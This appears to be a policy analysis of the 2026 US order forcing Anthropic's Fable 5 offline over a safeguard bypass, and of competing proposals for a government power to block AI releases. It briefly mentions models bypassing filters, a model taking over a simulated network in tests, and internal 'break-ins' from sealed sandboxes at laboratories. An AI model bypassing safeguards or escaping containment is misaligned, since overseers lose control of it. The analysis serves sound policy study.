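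Anthropic had no obvious body to appeal to. It could apply for a licence, but licences for individual exports are of little use for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Suing would take time, so it negotiated. On 18 June four House members from both parties, including Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, sent Lutnick 12 questions. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other models could do the same things, what would persuade it to lift the controls, and who would decide. A company needs these answers the day it receives such an order.

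Kessler later confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licences as well, but he said they do not have to review "is informed" letters. Commerce could therefore impose a worldwide restriction with less review than it would normally need to approve a single export.

Foreign users had the least protection. The order treated a Canadian hospital the same as a hostile intelligence service. The government's first exception was for American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones. Lawfare reports that Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised a new model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to consider open-weight models. Encouraging the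 use of open-weight models may be the order's most damaging side effect, because they are the only kind that governments cannot recall.

There is no public estimate of what the shutdown cost. If it cost Anthropic and its customers, say, $200m, it would have had to cut the chance of a $10bn attack by at least two percentage points to be worthwhile. Attackers could still use every other model, so the shutdown removed only the help that Fable 5 gave beyond what those models offered. If Anthropic's tests are right, Fable 5 gave almost no extra help with the flaws Amazon found. The shutdown could then have been worth its cost only if the technique, or another like it, could have unlocked much more help.

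### The case for acting fast, and the case against

Speed is the best argument for what the government did. Both models were offline less than two days after Jassy's call. California took nearly seven months to pass SB 1047, and the European Commission sent its first questions about a month and a half after the attack on Hugging Face. Officials had a specific warning from a company that knew the model well and, as a large investor in Anthropic, could lose money by giving it. AISI's tests had already shown that an earlier Mythos model could take over a simulated company network. Because Anthropic kept the weights, the shutdown was complete, and Commerce could reverse it once officials were satisfied.

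On that view, the government delayed a risk by 18 days and got a better filter and closer cooperation in return. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had paused access or begun fixing the bypass when officials first asked.

The need for speed did not justify the order's breadth. Anthropic could already send blocked requests to a weaker model, so officials could have asked it to send all computer security questions there while they investigated, leaving Fable 5 available for everything else. Sacks says officials gave Amodei the choice of fixing the model, but 90 minutes is too short to train and test a classifier. Rasser (2026) similarly complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks both a standard way to evaluate such risks and proportionate remedies for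 them. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of oversight called export control the "least answerable instrument" available.

In June the administration imposed a public ban on Anthropic but made a request of OpenAI, and its history with Anthropic makes favouritism hard to rule out. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance at home. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and labelled it a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given an American business. Sacks had also accused Anthropic of scaremongering to win favourable regulation.

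None of this proves that officials acted out of spite. Fable 5 was already on sale when the warning came and GPT-5.6 was not, which by itself could explain the different treatment. An official also told Axios that no other model met the standard Mythos had set. But officials never published that standard, so outsiders could not tell whether the decision was fair or vindictive. A published test and written reasons would have protected the government as well as the company.

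The order may also have helped the countries it was meant to guard against. CEPA argues that it hurt cyber defenders, angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground. Just over two weeks is too short to change who leads in AI, but customers abroad now have to consider that an American model could suddenly become unavailable. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

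### The August deadline and the September accord

The order of 2 June gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop the classified test and design the voluntary framework. Even if finished on time, the framework would have left most of the problems with Fable 5 unsolved. The order requires agencies to arrange early access and help choose partners. It does not cover what should happen if officials find a danger and the developer disagrees, or if somebody finds a bypass after release. Anthropic had given officials early access to Fable 5's safeguards, but the dispute still began three days after launch.

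On 29 September, two months after that deadline, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

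Under the accord, an auditor who visits regularly could examine internal tests, where that summer's break-ins began, whereas the June order concerns models that are nearly ready for partners. But companies could hire lenient auditors, as they could in Illinois, though Illinois made its audits compulsory.

Trump promised to name somebody to oversee the accord. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). By the start of December, Congress had made neither the June framework nor the accord compulsory. If a developer had refused to hold back a model that officials thought dangerous, the officials would have had to rely on a law written for another purpose, as Commerce did in June.

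## Proposals to let government block a release

On 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would let officials restrict a dangerous model through a published procedure. It released the proposal, called the *Advanced AI Framework*, with an essay in which Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed safety tests. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Axios judged that the company's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

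### Which developers and which dangers

The framework would cover companies that develop models using more than 10^25 calculations, the EU's threshold. They must also earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research. The spending test improves on California's SB 53, because it would cover a rich laboratory that had not yet sold anything. But a company that earned $400m and spent $900m would be exempt, however dangerous its model. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may eventually need less computing, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense.

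Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. Anthropic chose these because they could soon cause severe harm that would be hard to reverse. The list leaves out most of the harms that led to the chatbot and deepfake laws.

The proposal would let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks, as Quartz (2026) reported, before anyone has been harmed. Anthropic recommends following SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to 50 deaths or $1bn of damage. Those figures describe how bad a possible outcome must be before a developer has to guard against it. A model with a 2 per cent chance of causing $10bn of damage, as in the earlier example, would easily meet the damage threshold.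 Officials could still argue about whether 2 per cent is "material", because the definition gives no minimum probability.

The duty to report incidents within 15 days depends more on actual harm. As in SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face probably would not have qualified. The FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026) lists loss of control of a model without that condition, so it would have been much more likely to cover the attack.

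### The grounds for stopping a model

Under the framework, a developer would have to publish a system card with each major release, publish a risk report at least every six months, and engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, use the company's most capable models and publish a review, leaving out only confidential information. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, officials could rate them and assign the best ones at random. Illinois's audit law has no such protection.

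Anthropic is less definite about the power to block, and offers it as one of several "possible approaches". A government agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not sufficiently disinterested.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards.

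The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic also suggests ways to prevent arbitrary decisions. The agency might have to sue for each remedy, though in an emergency it could issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless a court upheld it. It could act only on the four grounds, not on its own assessment of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and a developer could challenge a decision in a fast court process. Anthropic had none of these protections when Commerce acted against Fable 5.

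The comparison with aircraft obscures a gap in the framework, which does not require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model. The proposed power is therefore closer to grounding an aircraft than to certifying one. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it, but an AI company could publish a system card, release the model the same day, and hear the evaluator's objections months later.

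Barring the agency from using its own judgement would prevent officials from acting on a political grudge, but it would also prevent them from acting on secret intelligence that the evaluator never saw. Decisions would then depend almost entirely on the evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. thezvi doubts that mandatory reports would restrain a company determined to get around them. He claims that Anthropic already has one safety framework written to satisfy SB 53 and another that it actually uses.

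### Extending the power to training and internal use

The June framework required developers to report on riskier models that they used internally, but its remedies concerned deployment. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei called for regulators to have power over earlier stages too. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. According to Mynavi News, regulators could follow clear procedures to block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk.

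The essay also changes what regulators would examine. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists national security as an area for mandatory tests, alongside biology, hacking and loss of control. Every frontier developer would become legally required to have embedded evaluators and to observe the wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

The most ambitious proposal would block the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. According to Johnson, Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. He suggests that a new law could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted. He does not propose values for the thresholds.

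These powers would cover the stage when the 2026 break-ins happened. An assessment written before training cannot include test results, but an inspector could examine how well the developer protected its weights, sealed its sandboxes and handled earlier incidents. At OpenAI, a written assessment on 7 July might have changed nothing, since staff believed they had closed the routes they knew about. An embedded evaluator who had seen the alarms of 27 June and 5 July, and could alert a regulator, would have had a better chance of stopping the test.

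Power over training also makes the regulator's mistakes more serious. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. The protections in the June framework partly answer him, but Anthropic presented them as options. They would also be harder to apply to training, because much of the evidence would be secret and outsiders could not easily tell whether officials had treated two companies alike.

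### OpenAI's alternative and the bill in Congress

OpenAI published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the main difference is that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a deployment. It adds that most of what OpenAI's plan needs to work does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. OpenAI took a similar position on a Massachusetts bill. It objected to the AI provisions and recommended annual outside audits like those in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

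On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Like Jakub Pachocki's earlier plan, OpenAI's essay relies on perplexity thresholds, and developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

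The essay leaves out the details that would make its limits binding. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay gives governments no specific role and does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures because the company calculates them with internal code. Competitors who agreed to hold back their products might also face antitrust claims, so even an agreement among companies could need government help.

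The table compares these requests with the American AI Security Act, the House bill that would send new models to the National Security Agency.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Sanction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | An agency, possibly through a court | Fines, a ban on further releases, limits on models in use | Company proposal |
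| Amodei, November | Unacceptable risk, or a capability threshold passed without matching safeguards | A qualified agency | A block on training, internal use or release | Outline for a law |
| OpenAI, November | A capability threshold passed without sufficient safeguards | Not stated | Not stated | Company proposal |
| American AI Security Act | A developer wants to release a new frontier model | The National Security Agency | No release until the review ends or the deadline passes | Introduced on 10 November |

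The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised in September to make AI regulation a top priority. President Trump could veto a bill, and he has argued for lighter rules, saying China might otherwise catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

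The record in the states is not encouraging for those who want government to have the power to block a release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that followed industry practice became law. Congress could also override the state laws that passed. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that Trump wants it to do so, and that Anthropic is opposed unless Congress passes a "rigorous" law to replace them.

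### Drugs, aircraft and the missing safety test

Amodei compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs because all are useful but can kill many people if companies make them badly. In each industry the maker knows far more than the buyer, and one faulty design can harm people in many places. Drug and aircraft regulators check products before sale and can withdraw them later. The rules bind every company, so a careful one does not lose business for following them.

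But both regulators can rely on tests that most experts accept. In a typical drug trial, researchers give a particular dose to some patients with a particular disease and not to others, then compare the results on a measure they chose beforehand. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and attackers change their methods after the test.

Rare disasters are a bigger problem. If a system never fails in n independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about

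3 / n.

To show that a model causes a disaster in fewer than one in a million uses, testers would need about three million uses without a disaster, all of them typical of what real users and attackers do. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a prototype for three billion hours, so engineers measure how often each part fails and calculate the risk for the whole aircraft. Nobody can do this for a language model, because researchers do not understand its internal workings well enough to divide it into parts with known failure rates.

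There are therefore useful tests of AI models' dangerous abilities, but no agreed test of their safety. AISI could show that Mythos Preview was able to take over a simulated network, but no comparable test could show that the model, with filters, was safe to sell to millions of people. A law that required developers to prove safety would either block every powerful model or let developers pass with weak proof. Under Anthropic's text, blocking a release instead depends on somebody finding a significant risk. Risk is easier to demonstrate than safety, but dangers that nobody finds would not stop a release.

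The drug timetable would not suit AI either. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process. A frontier model would be many generations out of date by then. In the same essay, Amodei asks drug regulators to move faster.

Good tests are not enough if the company controls what the regulator learns. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and grounded it in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. AI evaluators depend even more on the developer, because they need its permission to see most of the evidence.

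### Verification without a power to block

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, rejects both a drug-style licence and inaction. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that frontier AI carries too many kinds of risk for one licensing body to understand. He also fears that the AI industry or its opponents would put political pressure on it. Limiting the regulator to four risks, as Anthropic proposes, helps with the range of risks but not with the political pressure.

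Ball would make transparency rules like California's national and pay government specialists to test models for threats to national security. A network of private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, would inspect the largest developers to check whether their safeguards matched their claims. These organisations already exist and can hire experts more easily than a government department.

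Ball does not say who would pay the inspectors or what would happen if they found a false claim. A company could be honest about a dangerous model and release it anyway. His plan would therefore work best where bad publicity hurts a company more than delay does. Anthropic's framework relies on the same kind of private evaluator, so the main disagreement is over whether an agency should be able to act on what the evaluator finds.

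Another option is to pass no new law and rely on courts, consumer protection and criminal law. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson favour little new regulation, and they objected when the government forced Fable 5 offline. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) quotes them arguing that even people who dislike Anthropic's approach to regulation should condemn "this escalation of government intervention". Their objection is consistent with their wider view, but it exposes a weakness in relying on existing law, which includes the export powers that Commerce used. Congress would have to change the law to limit those powers.

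### Queues, incumbents and open weights

David Sacks calls the idea of an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports his three main objections: models would be held up awaiting approval, the United States would fall behind China, and only Anthropic could easily comply, so the rules would eliminate competition from start-ups and open models.

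Licensing risks creating a queue of models waiting for evaluation. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. If each needed a separate six-week evaluation, Google alone could occupy four teams at once. The deadline in the American AI Security Act would limit the wait, but an overloaded agency would then let models through without finishing its checks. Anthropic's framework avoids the queue because developers don't have to wait for approval, but this also means a dangerous model could reach the public before the government blocks it.

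The effect on competition with China depends on whether delays accumulate. If the developer can keep working on the next model during a six-week review, each model arrives six weeks late, but the delays add up if all work has to stop during each review. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a fixed six-week wait would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead. He would protect the rest by blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres.

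Kahn answers the objection about incumbents by noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. The comparison is weak because a restaurant costs far less to open than a frontier laboratory. Amodei gives a better answer, that the rules Anthropic favours exempt smaller companies or less capable models. But the exemption ends abruptly once a company's annual revenue passes $500m. Suppose compliance costs $50m a year. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65bn a year in August, would spend less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while a company that had just passed the threshold would spend 10 per cent. The rule would spare start-ups but weigh most heavily on a company that was becoming a serious competitor. Legislators could reduce this problem by increasing the duties gradually with revenue.

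Open-weights models are the hardest case. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) does not believe him, and notes that Anthropic did not sign an industry letter defending such models even after OpenAI and Google had signed it.

The June framework does not mention a ban, but an evaluator would have to judge whether a model was dangerous after taking its safeguards into account. Users can remove the safeguards from published weights, so a careful evaluator would give them little credit. A model that Anthropic could sell behind filters might therefore fail the same evaluation if its weights were published. There is a good reason to judge open models more strictly, since nobody can recall published weights, but doing so would still favour companies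 that keep their models closed.

A national rule also has little effect on weights that a foreign company has already published. This limits what any of these laws can achieve, though it does not justify ignoring the most capable models, which American companies mostly keep on their own computers.

### One disputed test under each design

Suppose an American developer has finished a model and wants to release it. With the filters on, its own testers get the model to take over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. An outside evaluator succeeds in four of ten. The developer replies that the evaluator's network was unrealistically easy to attack. Part of the difference may be luck. If both teams had the same true success rate, results at least this far apart would occur about 30 per cent of the time. If the results were 10 in 100 and 40 in 100, luck would be a very unlikely explanation.

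Under existing law, the developer could release the model unless officials repurposed a power such as export control to block it. If criminals later used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital could sue, but it would have to prove that the model contributed to the attack and that the developer had not taken reasonable care. The evaluator's result would help the hospital's case because the developer had seen the warning.

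Under Ball's plan, the inspector could tell the public that the developer's filters did not work as claimed. Customers might then avoid the model, but nobody could block its release on that evidence. Under OpenAI's November proposal, the developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards, but the essay does not say who would judge between the two tests.

Anthropic's framework would give the evaluator's opinion legal force. A score of four in ten would not be enough to block a release, because the evaluator would have to conclude that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. A simulated company network is very different from a power grid, so the developer could reasonably dispute that conclusion in court. If the evaluator decided that the risk was small, worried officials could act only by showing that the evaluation was inadequate. The model might already be on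 sale during this process.

Under Amodei's November outline, an agency could intervene while the developer was still training the model or using it only internally. The agency would have to show that the model posed an unacceptable risk, or that it had passed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Passing a threshold might be simpler to prove, but only after somebody had defined the threshold, for example by deciding whether one success in ten attempts was enough.

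A drug-style licence would put the burden of proof on the developer, so an unresolved dispute would keep the model off the market. Under the milder American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency could require changes before release, but the developer could go ahead if the agency was still undecided after 60 days. Either rule would give the developer a strong reason to pay for a few hundred more attempts before release, which would show whether the gap between the two results was due to chance.
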